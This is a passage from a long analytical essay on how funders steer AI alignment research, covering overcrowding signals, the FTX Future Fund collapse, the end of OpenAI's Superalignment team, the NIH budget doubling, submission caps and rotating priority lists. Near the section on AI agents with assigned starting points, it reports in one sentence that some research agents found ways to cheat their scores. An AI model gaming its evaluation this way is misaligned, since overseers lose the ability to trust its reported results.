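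Counting people is better than counting papers, but author lists are an imperfect way to do it. Names are easy to add to a paper, and an author may have spent a week on the project or a year. Funders could instead ask research groups how many months their members spent on each topic. That would be more work than searching a database, but AI-written papers wouldn't inflate the total.

Any count can also show a decline that hasn't happened, because data for the latest year are often incomplete. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts organizations and full-time staff. Its graph flattens in 2025, apparently because its data date from September, before the rest of that year's organizations were founded. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies topics as emerging, booming, mature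 or declining, partly by their growth from 2023 to 2025. It includes 7,269 papers from 2025 for a group of five conferences, but *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts 12,391 at just three of those conferences, so at least 41% seem to be missing. A topic that grew from 100 papers to 150 would seem to shrink to 90 if 40% of the later papers were missing.

### When crowding comes before a breakthrough

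Researchers also rush into directions that are about to succeed. Good Science Project's *Making Our Own Luck* describes an attempt to predict biomedical breakthroughs using patterns from 21 known ones. The signal is a surge of scientists who change direction to work on a new idea and cite it. A funder that treated a high share of newcomers as a warning might withdraw when the direction was becoming most valuable. But known breakthroughs are a biased sample, because they leave out the rushes that led nowhere.

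Narrowing is also an ambiguous sign that a direction has too many researchers. Chavalarias and Cointet (2013), in *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, found that scientific fields typically become more cohesive after they emerge, and that a field's density is correlated with its short-term survival. A young direction might therefore lose variety because its researchers have found a productive shared approach.

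One way to distinguish the two cases is to see whether the work spreads beyond the people who started it. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang and Evans (2023) measured how far ideas in biomedicine had reached new authors, institutions and subfields. Popular ideas that stayed within the same circle were more likely to suddenly lose attention. Research on using stem cells to repair the heart collapsed in this way, while cancer immunotherapy spread more widely and kept growing. Collapse was also more likely where elite scientists produced more of the work, according to Kang and Evans's summary of the paper. In more than 80% of the subfields that collapsed, funders kept making new grants afterwards.

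By this test, sparse autoencoders look healthier than their critics suggest. Lamsiyah and colleagues include 11 studies from 2026 on speech or on models that combine text with images, and none from 2024. But most of this spread to new areas came after DeepMind's decision, so it couldn't have guided anyone in early 2025. Ideas can also spread because they are fashionable, so a funder would need to check whether the new groups had tested the technique against alternatives or merely adopted it.

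### The record a warning sign would need

To show that a sign works, someone has to use it to make predictions before the outcome is known. *Topical Phase Transitions* did something similar for surges. It set the criteria for an early warning using data from 2017 to 2021, applied them to 223 AI topics as of 2022, and then checked which topics at least tripled their annual number of papers by 2025.

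| | Tripled | Did not triple |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 19 | 52 |
| No warning | 11 | 141 |

Of the topics the warning flagged, 27% tripled, twice the 13.5% rate among all topics. The flagged topics included 63% of those that tripled. Interpretability grew 4.4-fold but wasn't flagged, because it wasn't new enough to meet the criteria. An equally accurate sign of overcrowding would help a funder decide which directions to examine closely, but a funder that cut every flagged direction would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

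Overcrowding is harder to check than a surge. A fall in papers doesn't prove it, because people also leave a direction when they have solved its main problems. A fair test would fix the warning sign and its threshold in advance, apply them to every direction on a list, and ask experts several years later whether the last people to join each one would have done more good elsewhere. The experts should judge every direction without knowing which ones were flagged, so that they can also find cases the sign missed.

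The 23 alignment directions in the funding tally are also too few to test these signs, since at a rate of 13.5% only about three would become overcrowded. Researchers would have to test the signs on machine learning more broadly, and perhaps on biomedicine, then check whether they also work in alignment.

Acting on the warnings would make them harder to evaluate. If a funder stopped promoting a direction because of a warning, and this kept the direction from becoming overcrowded, the warning would seem to have been wrong. A funder could avoid this by recording its warnings privately for a few years before using them. It could also act on a random half of the warnings and compare what happened to the directions in each half.

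## What happens when a funder leaves abruptly

Some people think that a surge of researchers into a direction does little harm until the sponsor leaves. Newcomers learn the direction's methods, publish and train others. If their salaries stop, they may have spent two years acquiring skills that nobody will pay them to use, and the direction may lose them just as they become productive. On this view, funders should worry more about how they end funding than about how many people they attract.

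### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, part of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's charitable foundation, made the most abrupt exit in the field's history. It launched in February 2022 and planned to spend $100 million to $1 billion in its first year on improving humanity's long-term prospects. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's team resigned and told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honor its commitments.

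The fund did try to steer people. It published lists of project ideas, and its open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. But only 15 of the 69 projects it chose from that call were about AI, and the others ranged from biosecurity to space governance. The fund hadn't built up a single alignment direction, so we can learn more from its collapse about what happens to people than about what happens to a direction.

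Estimates of the money involved vary widely because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Causes included |
|---|---|---|
| $132 million | All 262 grants and investments by June 2022 | All |
| $160 million | Commitments by the fund's own staff by 1 September 2022 | All |
| Over $50 million | Further commitments by regrantors, outsiders who could recommend grants from budgets the fund gave them | All |
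| About $32 million | An outside estimate of grants from February to August, based on the fund's database | AI safety |
| $18.7 million | Grants that one public tally lists by name for the same months | AI safety |

The $160 million comes from Fortune (2022). ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds the regrantors' share. The $160 million covers every cause, while the $18.7 million covers only AI safety. The public tally, which treats the $160 million as a pledge made at launch, is therefore wrong to compare the two as if the fund had paid only 12% of what it promised.

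The fund reported in June that AI had received $20 million, about 15% of the total. If AI kept that share, it would account for about $32 million of the $210 million. That matches the outside estimate, although the two figures cover slightly different periods. None of these figures measures how much money reached grantees before the bankruptcy.

### Who lost support

Most of the money went to large grants, but many grantees had small ones. In June, 119 of the 262 grants were for less than $50,000 and totaled only $2 million, while the 41 largest totaled $109 million. Measuring the damage in dollars therefore gives very little weight to nearly half the grants, although someone living on $40,000 may have had less to fall back on than an organization with several donors.

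Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, described Korbinian Kettnaker, who lost a promised $158,000 grant before any of it arrived. He had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on that money. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each, though Howcroft doesn't say how many had to stop work.

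People who had already received their money risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law can require this for payments made in the 90 days before a filing, and one student with more than $150,000 was already trying to give it back. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), FTX's new managers also sought records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received at least $6.5 million. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk, returned all its FTX funds. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had spent almost all of its roughly $4 million by the time FTX collapsed. It offered a large part of its remaining assets as a settlement, but FTX refused.

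*FTX examiner report*, a forum post about the official investigation, says that FTX recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. That figure covers donations from the whole FTX group to all causes. The deadline for new claims against grantees didn't pass until November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, so some organizations spent two years unsure whether they could keep their grants.

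A funder that leaves can withhold future payments but usually can't take back past ones, so a typical exit does less harm than FTX's did.

### Who replaced the money

Open Philanthropy quickly invited applications from affected grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. People could apply if FTX had never paid them, or if it had paid them and they wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy later recorded $753,162 in grants to help individuals change careers, enough for about five grants the size of Kettnaker's. That figure excludes its emergency support for organizations.

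The collapse also affected people who had never applied to FTX. Open Philanthropy said it would have to raise its standard for grants, since it was now the main source of money for a growing community. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimated that the field had lost several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding, far more than FTX had committed to AI safety. According to the same analysis, by September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which often supports individual researchers, was short by $450,000 a month, partly because of changes in its relationship with Open Philanthropy.

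Other donors gave more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants rose from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, an increase larger than the total of the AI safety grants the tally lists for FTX. It isn't clear how much of this went to people who had lost FTX money.

The field as a whole kept growing after FTX collapsed, though the collapse ended or interrupted some people's work. The keyword search described earlier found 427 AI safety preprints from 2022 and 890 from 2023. This doesn't show that the collapse was harmless, because ChatGPT came out in the same month as the collapse and drew many people to the subject. There might have been more papers if FTX had survived.

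### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI itself survived, but in May 2024 it dissolved the team behind the Superalignment grants, three months after applications closed. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left.

OpenAI seems to have honored the grants. At least one researcher had an award by April, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* includes $9.9 million of the program's $10 million in its total for 2024, though that doesn't prove every payment arrived. There are no public reports of canceled awards, but there is no public list of winners to check either. It's unclear whether grantees kept the Slack workspace and office hours OpenAI had promised.

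OpenAI doesn't appear to have held a second round. Anyone whose one-year fellowship ended in spring 2025 would have needed another sponsor. The Next Web reports that OpenAI announced a new fellowship for outside researchers in April 2026, with a stipend, computing credits and mentoring from September to February. Its listed priorities include safety evaluation, robustness and oversight of AI agents, but not weak-to-strong generalization. By then, OpenAI had also disbanded the 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor.

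The research agenda moved to Anthropic much sooner. Leike joined within weeks and said his team there would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Two years later, Anthropic published an experiment with automated weak-to-strong researchers, which combined two of those topics. Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

Weak-to-strong generalization was therefore never an orphaned agenda, meaning one whose main sponsor has left while its questions remain open. A rival company wanted the same people and could pay them, so the agenda had a new sponsor almost as soon as it lost the first. A graduate student on a Superalignment fellowship may have had fewer options than Leike did, and nobody seems to have checked what happened to the fellows.

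### Why agent foundations shrank

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized agents, including how a rational agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made it its main subject in 2013. In Silva's count of conference papers, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety research in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The field seems to have died out when its supporters left.

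Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but its number of papers rose slightly, from 6 out of 34 to about 8 out of 1,282. Growth elsewhere is enough to explain the whole decline in share, even if nobody left. It doesn't explain why agent foundations attracted almost none of the newcomers.

MIRI wasn't short of money when the field began to grow, which counts against a shortage of money as the reason. In 2021 it received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and about $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. Together these would have covered more than two years of its budget of around $7.5 million a year. In the funding tally, agent foundations also received more grant money per preprint than the average direction, although the search terms miss much of the older work.

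MIRI changed its mission in January 2024, putting policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and no funder had forced the change. MIRI's agent foundations researchers left that year, and some continued the work elsewhere.

MIRI's change of course also came too late to explain most of the fall. Silva counts 37 agent foundations papers over six years, with 6 in 2020 and 8 in 2025, which leaves 23 for 2021 to 2024. Even if all 23 appeared before 2024, they would be only 8% of the safety papers from 2021 to 2023. The share had therefore at least halved before MIRI changed course.

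The most likely explanation is that language models gave newcomers something easier to do. Agent foundations required years of mathematics and offered few results that anyone could test. Funders noticed the same change, so their preferences and researchers' choices probably shifted at the same time. FTX's collapse may have made things slightly worse. The FTX fund had announced $1.5 million for alignment theory under Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, but it isn't clear how much of that he received.

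Silva's count shows that people who work on agent foundations publish very little at the large conferences. It can't show how many of them there are, because much of their research appears on online forums.

### Directions that disappear by succeeding

A research direction can also disappear from discussions of safety because everyone has started using it. Reward modeling, which predicts the answers people will prefer, began partly as alignment research. The funding tally lists no milestone for it after 2017, but companies absorbed it into reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the number of preprints on that technique grew much faster than the safety field did.

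Reward modeling researchers' skills became more valuable when companies took over the work, so a philanthropist who stopped funding reward modeling in 2018 would have done it little lasting harm. Companies don't have the same reason to fund agent foundations, because they don't need a theory of idealized agents to sell a product.

Even when companies absorb a line of research, some of its questions can still lack a sponsor. A company that trains chatbots on people's ratings wants to know how to make the ratings cheaper and the chatbot more popular. It has less reason to study what happens when people can no longer judge the answers, one of the problems that most concerned alignment researchers. Researchers took up that problem under new names, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization.

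A count of papers can't distinguish these outcomes if it searches only for the direction's old name. It would be better to list the direction's main open questions when its sponsor leaves, then check a few years later whether anyone has answered them or is still working on them. If so, the direction has survived, even if the work now has another label. If the methods are widely used but nobody is studying when they fail, companies have adopted the useful part and dropped the rest.

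### The NIH doubling

American biomedical research has better data on what happens to people after a boom. Congress doubled the NIH's budget from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. Over the next several years, the budget grew more slowly than the cost of research. The NIH's figures for its main research grants, rounded here, show what followed.

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
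|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 24,000 | 7,400 | 31% |
| 2003 | 35,000 | 10,400 | 30% |
| 2006 | 46,000 | 9,100 | 20% |

The doubling didn't make grants easier to win, because applications grew as fast as awards. Universities had used the money to build laboratories and hire scientists who would need grants of their own. When funding stopped growing, applications kept rising. If the number of awards had stayed at its 2003 level, the extra applications alone would have lowered the success rate to 23%.

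Part of that increase came from people who reapplied after being turned down. But training also takes years, so a student who started a PhD in 2002, when money was plentiful, would typically have finished around 2008. American universities awarded roughly a third more biology doctorates in 2008 than in 2003, so many of the trainees recruited during the boom were looking for jobs after it had ended.

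New grants can also suddenly become scarce when a budget merely stops growing. The NIH usually pays for each year of a grant out of that year's budget. Suppose every grant lasts four years and the budget has been growing by 15% a year, about the rate during the doubling. New grants then take up about 30% of the budget. In the first year without growth, the only money for new grants comes from grants that have just ended, which took up about 20% of the budget, so new grants fall by a third.

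The actual fall in awards was less steep, partly because the budget didn't stop growing all at once. The doubling also didn't cause every problem in biomedical careers. The age at which scientists won their first major grant had been rising for decades before 2003.

The NIH case is the strongest evidence that the surge itself did harm. The slowdown determined when the harm came, but it hurt so many people largely because the surge had recruited so many. A smaller or slower surge would have left fewer of them competing for the same grants.

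Alignment could be more exposed than biomedicine was. Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its AI safety spending in 2025 and expected to nearly triple it in 2026. If a funder paid two-year grants a year at a time and its budget had been doubling annually, its new grants would halve in the first year that the budget stayed level. A funder that sets aside the full cost of each grant at the start avoids this problem, but its grantees will still need new money when their grants end. Many alignment researchers could take jobs at AI companies instead, which would protect their incomes but perhaps not their research directions.

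### What nobody has tracked

The NIH publishes success rates every year, but nobody appears to have followed alignment grantees over time, as Madsen and Nielsen did with British scientists. We therefore don't know how many became stranded researchers, meaning people who moved to a direction for a program and had no support in it afterwards. Kettnaker's story is public because a reporter found him. Someone who took a software job when her grant ended would not show up in counts of papers or organizations.

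The FTX collapse is an unusually good test case for what happens when a funder leaves abruptly. The bankruptcy had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research, and it hit some grantees after they had been paid in full and others before they had received anything. Archived copies of the FTX Future Fund's website list many of their names. A researcher could compare the two groups today to see who still works on AI safety, who still works on the same questions, and who funded that work.

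The groups wouldn't be perfectly comparable. Early grantees may have been better known to the fund, and some of those who had been paid spent two years worrying about having to repay the money. The fund had also made only 76 AI grants by June 2022, so the comparison could detect only a large effect. Even so, if people who lost their grants were now about as likely to be working in the field as those who kept them, that would be good evidence that other funders and employers can make up for a funder's sudden exit. If they were much less likely to be, the field's rapid growth since 2022 would have hidden a serious loss.

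## Caps and rotating priority lists

If a surge does harm because it draws in more people than later budgets can support, a funder could try to keep the surge small. It could limit how much money goes to one topic or person, change the topics it promotes, or promote so many that no single one draws a crowd. But a funder controls only its own money and announcements, so researchers may still crowd into a topic.

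### Limits on money

A cap is a limit, set in advance, on the money, grants or applications allowed for one topic, institution or person. Suppose 300 researchers each submit a proposal on one topic. The funder would have paid for 40 of them, but a cap allows only 10. If funded applicants work on the topic full-time and the rest drop it, the cap cuts the number of people entering the topic from 40 to 10. If all 300 spend a fifth of their time on the topic whether or not they are funded, it gains the equivalent of 60 full-time researchers with or without the cap.

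A cap would probably do more where winning applicants shift their research toward a call's topic further than losing applicants do, as they did in Myers's study of American health research. It does least when people treat a call as evidence that a topic matters, since they can act on that without the money. The Swedish study of funding calls points toward this second case, because losers shifted about as much as winners.

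A cap might even make the topic more attractive. In the example, the cap cuts an applicant's chances from about 1 in 8 to 1 in 30, and a grant that few people win looks better on a CV. Nobody seems to have measured whether alignment researchers respond this way.

Worse odds should also put some people off. Myers found that scientists need far more money to move further from their past work. If a drop in expected money has the matching effect, cutting the odds to a quarter would mostly lose the people who had furthest to move, leaving applicants who already worked close to the topic. That is a poor result if the funder wanted to bring new people into a neglected direction.

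A cap's effect depends largely on how the funder explains it. If the funder writes that it will fund ten projects because 40 people already work on the topic and 50 would be enough, readers have a reason to look elsewhere. If it mentions only the ten awards, they may see a competition worth winning. The dagger in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was a soft version of the explained cap, because it discouraged applicants without setting a limit. Any number a funder names is still a guess, though, and a cap of 20 would do harm if the direction needed 40 people to get going.

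Topic caps also depend on where the funder draws the boundaries between topics. Open Philanthropy acknowledged overlap and ambiguity in how it grouped its 21 research areas. A researcher with a new way of reading a model's internal activations could plausibly have applied under activation monitoring, applications of white-box techniques or interpretability benchmarks. If one of these areas had reached a cap, she could have moved her proposal to another without changing the experiment.

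A cap on applications per institution stops one large laboratory from taking most of the money, but if many universities' strongest proposals are on the same fashionable topic, that topic ends up just as crowded, with the work spread over more places. A cap may also affect few institutions. The Alignment Project received about 800 applications from 466 institutions, fewer than two each on average, so a limit of two would have affected only the minority that sent more.

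### What happened when conferences limited submissions

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, is a current test of a cap on submissions per author. Its organizers worried that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, they allowed each author at most five submissions. The two previous conferences had each received about 800 submissions, and the organizers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list of submissions has 1,665.

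The cap may still have helped, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. STOC's organizers reported that submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had risen by 50% and 66%, while STOC's roughly doubled. But those conferences had earlier deadlines, and AI was getting better at mathematics throughout the autumn.

Submissions could double under a cap of five without anyone coming near the limit, for example if 1,000 people who used to submit one paper each now submit two. Newcomers can also add to the total. The list includes authors' names, so anyone could count how many people reached five. At least one person did, with five consecutive entries. If many authors stopped at exactly five, the cap probably kept some papers out, but if hardly any did, most of the growth came from people the cap never affected.

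The STOC call for papers also requires authors to post their work publicly under their own names and to record a 20–30 minute video explaining it. These rules add work to every submission, while the cap affects only the most prolific authors. Authors had a week or two after the paper deadline to send the video, so some of the 1,665 papers may drop out.

ICLR, one of the three big machine-learning conferences, set a much looser limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, which fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before. It also limited each author to one paper that had no qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of the previous year's submissions had none, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted more than one such paper, so the new rule would have affected at most 8% of all submissions. According to STOC's organizers, ICLR later received 60,000 submissions,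 up from 20,000.

Other venues have similar limits. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, allows 25 papers per author, and the journal TMLR introduced annual quotas in June 2026. ICLR's organizers warned that their rules could encourage "gift authorships", in which a qualified reviewer is listed as an author of work they didn't contribute to. Researchers could similarly get around a cap on grant applications by asking a colleague to be the lead applicant.

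All these limits are meant to protect reviewers' time, and an author can still submit five papers on the same subject. For funders, they show that capping individuals does little when most of the growth comes from new arrivals. Open Philanthropy let people submit as many expressions of interest as they liked. A limit would have cut the number of forms to read, but not the number of people applying if 1,000 of them each applied once for the same topic. A rule aimed at newcomers, like ICLR's, might reduce the numbers more. But newcomers are often the people a steering program hopes to attract, and ICLR's organizers say that many of the papers without a qualified reviewer were excellent.

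### How often to change the list

A rotating priority list is a list of promoted topics that the funder must revise at fixed intervals. Removing a topic once enough people are working on it reduces the number who join because of the funder's endorsement. The length of the interval matters a lot. Suppose 30 people a year join a promoted topic, and at some random moment it has enough people. Even if the funder notices immediately, it can't remove the topic until the next revision.

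| List revised every | Average wait | People who join during the wait | Time left for someone who needs 18 months to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6 months | 15 | None |
| 3 years | 18 months | 45 | 18 months |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 75 | 3.5 years |

An annual list looks best in every column except the last. Someone who has to learn a new field can't be ready before the list changes, so the people who respond will be those who already work in related areas and those who can make their work sound related. A researcher who studies how models mislead human raters could describe the same experiments as work on reward hacking one year, honesty the next and scalable oversight the year after. Each new description might take her an afternoon. The funder would get plenty of proposals every year and might wrongly think it was moving researchers into new areas.

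Annual revision could therefore prevent crowding mainly because the list wouldn't lead anyone to change topics. Keeping a list for five years gives people time to make a real change, but also leaves mistakes in place for longer. A funder can partly avoid this choice by staggering its topics, so that each stays on the list for five years and a fifth of the list changes annually. It could then stop adding topics of a kind that had become crowded, without cutting off people who had just retrained.

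The German Research Foundation (DFG) does something close to this. According to DFG's *Priority Programmes*, each program funds up to 30 projects on a theme for at most six years, in two three-year periods. New programs start every year. DFG chose 11 themes from 43 proposals for 2025, with about €72 million for the first three years, and 8 from 53 for 2026, with about €55 million. If DFG kept starting programs at that rate and each ran for the full six years, roughly 50 to 65 would be running at any time.

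Groups of scientists, rather than DFG, propose the themes, and DFG then holds an open call for projects in each funding period (Krückeberg, 2025, *Priority Programme / Schwerpunktprogramm (SPP)*). Because researchers give their views before DFG announces its own, they should be less likely to all copy the funder. But they will tend to propose themes they already work on, so relabeling can begin before a theme reaches the list. DFG can also fund other proposals on the same subject as a chosen theme, so the limit of 30 projects doesn't cap the whole topic.

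There doesn't seem to be a published evaluation of whether Priority Programmes limit crowding, though DFG has published studies of other schemes, such as its Clinical Research Units. The German example therefore shows that a staggered list is workable, but not that it prevents fashions. DFG could run a good test, because it accepted 19 proposed themes in those two years and turned down 77. If the accepted themes later grew much faster than the rejected ones that came closest to acceptance, being on the list probably made a difference. DFG could also check whether people stayed on a theme after its six years ended.

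The German timetable would be slow for alignment. Scientists propose a theme by 15 October, DFG usually decides the following March, and projects start the year after that, at least 14 months after the proposal. In the review by Lamsiyah and colleagues, the number of sparse autoencoder studies nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025. An alignment funder would probably need to revise its list more often, which would lead to more relabeling. It could check for relabeling by comparing each proposal with the applicant's earlier work, as Mancuso and Broström did with Swedish publications.

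Funders of alignment research don't seem to have committed to a timetable. Open Philanthropy expected its priorities to change but didn't say when. In February 2026, UK AISI announced that applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open that summer. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Anyone who had spent the spring preparing for the summer round had to seek other funding. Researchers are less likely to retrain for a topic if they can't tell when the funder will next ask for work on it.

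### Whether a long list spreads people out

A funder could avoid choosing a favorite by listing many topics at once. A researcher learns less from seeing a topic on a long list, because the list probably includes many topics that aren't especially good. Suppose she thinks a topic is equally likely to be worthwhile or not, and the list includes 90% of worthwhile topics and 40% of the others. Seeing the topic on the list then multiplies the odds that it is worthwhile by 90/40, or 2.25. If her own hunch is unfavorable, and such hunches are right 70% of the time, she should be 49% confident that the topic is worthwhile and would narrowly decide against working on it.

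Now suppose the funder also puts a star next to 60% of the worthwhile topics and 10% of the others. A star multiplies the odds that a topic is worthwhile by six, which raises her confidence to 72%, so she enters despite her hunch. A listing without a star doesn't change the odds, because 30% of the worthwhile topics and 30% of the others are listed without one. A funder that marks its favorites on a long list can therefore start the same cascade as one that publishes a short list.

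In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy starred 8 of the 21 areas, put a dagger next to 3 and left 10 unmarked. Adversarial machine learning, one of the call's five groups, had stars on four of its five areas. Researchers in this field try to make a model break its rules and then look for better defenses. Model transparency, the group that covers most of interpretability, had a star on one of its seven areas. Together with the request to look beyond sparse autoencoders, the stars favored variety within interpretability, which was already popular, while concentrating attention on adversarial machine learning.

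The daggers limited variety in a different way. Open Philanthropy put them next to more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Work in the last two areas is the most likely to produce a direction nobody had thought to list. A high bar may be sensible there, since such proposals are hard to judge. The call also allowed projects outside all 21 areas, but it gave priority to projects within them, so a researcher with an unusual idea had good reason to choose something more familiar.

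The number of areas is also a poor guide to where the money went. If Open Philanthropy had divided $40 million evenly, each area would have received about $1.9 million, yet a typical grant could be as large as $5 million. Good Ventures lists one grant related to the call, which gave Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, $1.1 million for projects with outside researchers. The listing doesn't include the areas those projects covered, and there seems to be no public breakdown of all the call's grants by area.

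Applications would be better evidence of crowding than grants, because they show what people wanted to work on before the funder chose among them. In its launch post, Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to understand the demand for funding. It could publish the number of expressions of interest in each area, which would show whether applicants favored the starred areas. They might have preferred those areas even without the stars, so in a future call the funder could pick 16 topics it liked about equally and star 8 of them at random. That comparison would be fair, though with so few topics it would detect only a large effect.

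The Alignment Project also took a broad approach, but its agenda covered some topics in more detail than others. UK AISI acknowledged that many of its alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate, and wanted to bring other areas up to a similar level in later versions. Someone looking for a project would have found more ready-made questions about debate than about most other topics. A list can therefore favor some topics without starring them, by making them easier to start on.

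The institute's choice of proposals could correct this or make it worse. It assessed each proposal for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, but none of these criteria concerns the balance among topics. If 40 of the 60 best proposals had been about debate, a funder using only these criteria would have funded all 40. We don't know how the 740 or so unfunded proposals were distributed among topics, because UK AISI hasn't published that.

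UK AISI published three examples chosen to show the range of its grants, so they may not be typical. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and incentives could keep AI systems safe, and whether designers could influence a system's behavior by choosing what it remembers. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The full list of 60 winners is public, and someone could sort it by topic in a day or two.

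Selection greatly reduced variety as measured by the number of countries represented. Applications came from 42 countries, but according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the winning projects came from eight. The drop may just reflect where the strongest teams were, and projects in eight countries can still cover many topics.

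Recruiting from several disciplines may do more for variety than lengthening the list. An economist who takes up alignment brings methods that few machine-learning researchers have, and her move doesn't take a researcher away from another alignment direction. But she can return to economics when the grant ends, and many of the British scientists in Madsen and Nielsen's study seem to have returned to their established subjects.

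### AI agents with assigned starting points

The closest thing to an experiment on spreading researchers out used AI agents. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents when they automated weak-to-strong research. They gave each agent in one team a different, deliberately vague research direction and gave the other team none. The agents could read each other's findings and reuse each other's code, so any of them could follow a promising lead.

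Claude sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families, such as filtering the data, combining several models, and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied the ideas were at each point. The agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few families, especially self-training. The team with assigned directions kept its ideas more varied, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

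Vague directions also worked better than detailed ones. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude prepare a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to choose from. Many were again about self-training, and others sounded sensible but failed when tried. The agents did much worse, although Wen and colleagues didn't repeat these trials at full scale. If people respond similarly, a funder that wants variety should describe a problem and let applicants work out the project. The hundred or so example projects that Open Philanthropy published might have narrowed what people proposed. But the examples were partly for newcomers who didn't know where to start, while the agents already knew a good deal about machine learning.

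The main comparison involved only one team of each kind. The nine agents in a team also read each other's results, so one lucky discovery could have raised the whole team's scores. The scores are imperfect because some agents found ways to cheat. The loss of variety in the team without directions is easier to believe than the exact size of the other team's advantage.

The result may not carry over to people. All the agents ran on the same model, so they were probably inclined to try similar things. A mathematician, an economist and a programmer would start with different ideas even if nobody assigned them any, and might gain less from being told to spread out. People also converge for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as the need for publications and jobs.

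Being assigned a bad direction also does much more harm to a person than to an agent. An agent whose method isn't working can try another within hours and loses nothing. A graduate student might need two years to find out, and would then have to look for work with few results to show and skills that hardly anyone else uses. Some people would refuse such an assignment, and others would accept the money and quietly work on the popular method. A funder that wanted people to explore unpopular approaches would have to pay them for long enough to recover from a failure.

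All the agents also worked on the same problem, so the experiment supports funding several approaches within a direction but doesn't show how many people should work on that direction rather than another. A fellowship could run a small version with people. A few MATS mentors, for example, could let half their fellows choose a method and assign each of the others a different one to start with. After six months, reviewers who didn't know which fellows were in which group could judge the results. The program would also need to check a few years later whether the fellows with assigned methods had found it harder to get jobs.

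## Sunset clauses and planned exits

A funder can't promise to support a research direction forever, but it can say in advance when it will stop. A sunset clause is a rule that a program ends on a set date unless the funder decides to renew it. People who join know beforehand how long the support is meant to last, a warning that the people who lost their FTX grants didn't have. Unlike a cap, a sunset clause doesn't limit how many people join.

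### What an end date changes

Many programs continue until someone decides to close them. A program's staff and the researchers who depend on it have good reasons to defend it, so anyone who wants to close it has to argue against them. A sunset clause makes closure the default, so supporters have to argue for renewal. This could help with overshoot in particular, because a direction with too many researchers may still be producing good work, so funders have no obvious reason to stop.

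If researchers believe the end date, it can also slow the inflow of new researchers before the program closes. Someone who joins a five-year program at the start might get two grants from it, while someone who needs 18 months to retrain would gain little by starting in the fourth year. People who want something permanent may not join even at the start.

A sunset clause sets a date for the program itself to end. A funder can make short, tapering or final exit grants without setting such a date. A short grant runs out after a year or two, but the program may go on making new grants indefinitely, and the researcher may reasonably hope for another. A tapering grant shrinks in steps, for instance from $100,000 to $70,000 and then $40,000, which gives her time to replace the money. A final exit grant is a last payment to someone the funder has decided to stop supporting.

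### Ten-year limits on American research centers

Since 1985, the US National Science Foundation has set up 80 Engineering Research Centers (ERCs), university groups that work with companies on new technology. It funds each center for up to ten years, according to the ERC Association. The program itself has no such limit and has kept opening new centers.

*Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) traces the time limit on NSF funding to a 1986 request from the White House budget office. A center that wants its funding renewed in the sixth year must submit a business plan for surviving without NSF. NSF then reduces its payments over the last two years of the award. A center can compete for a second award only if it proposes a substantially different vision.

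Of the 33 centers that had completed their terms by January 2010, 27 still existed. The ERC Association's *Major Impacts on Academic Engineering* gives a similar figure for 2019, 39 out of 47. These counts leave out centers that lost NSF funding early. NSF had set up 54 centers by 2009. It was still funding 15, and 33 had finished their terms, so six had apparently left early. Counting all six as closed would lower the 2010 survival rate from 82% to 69%, though at least one of them kept going.

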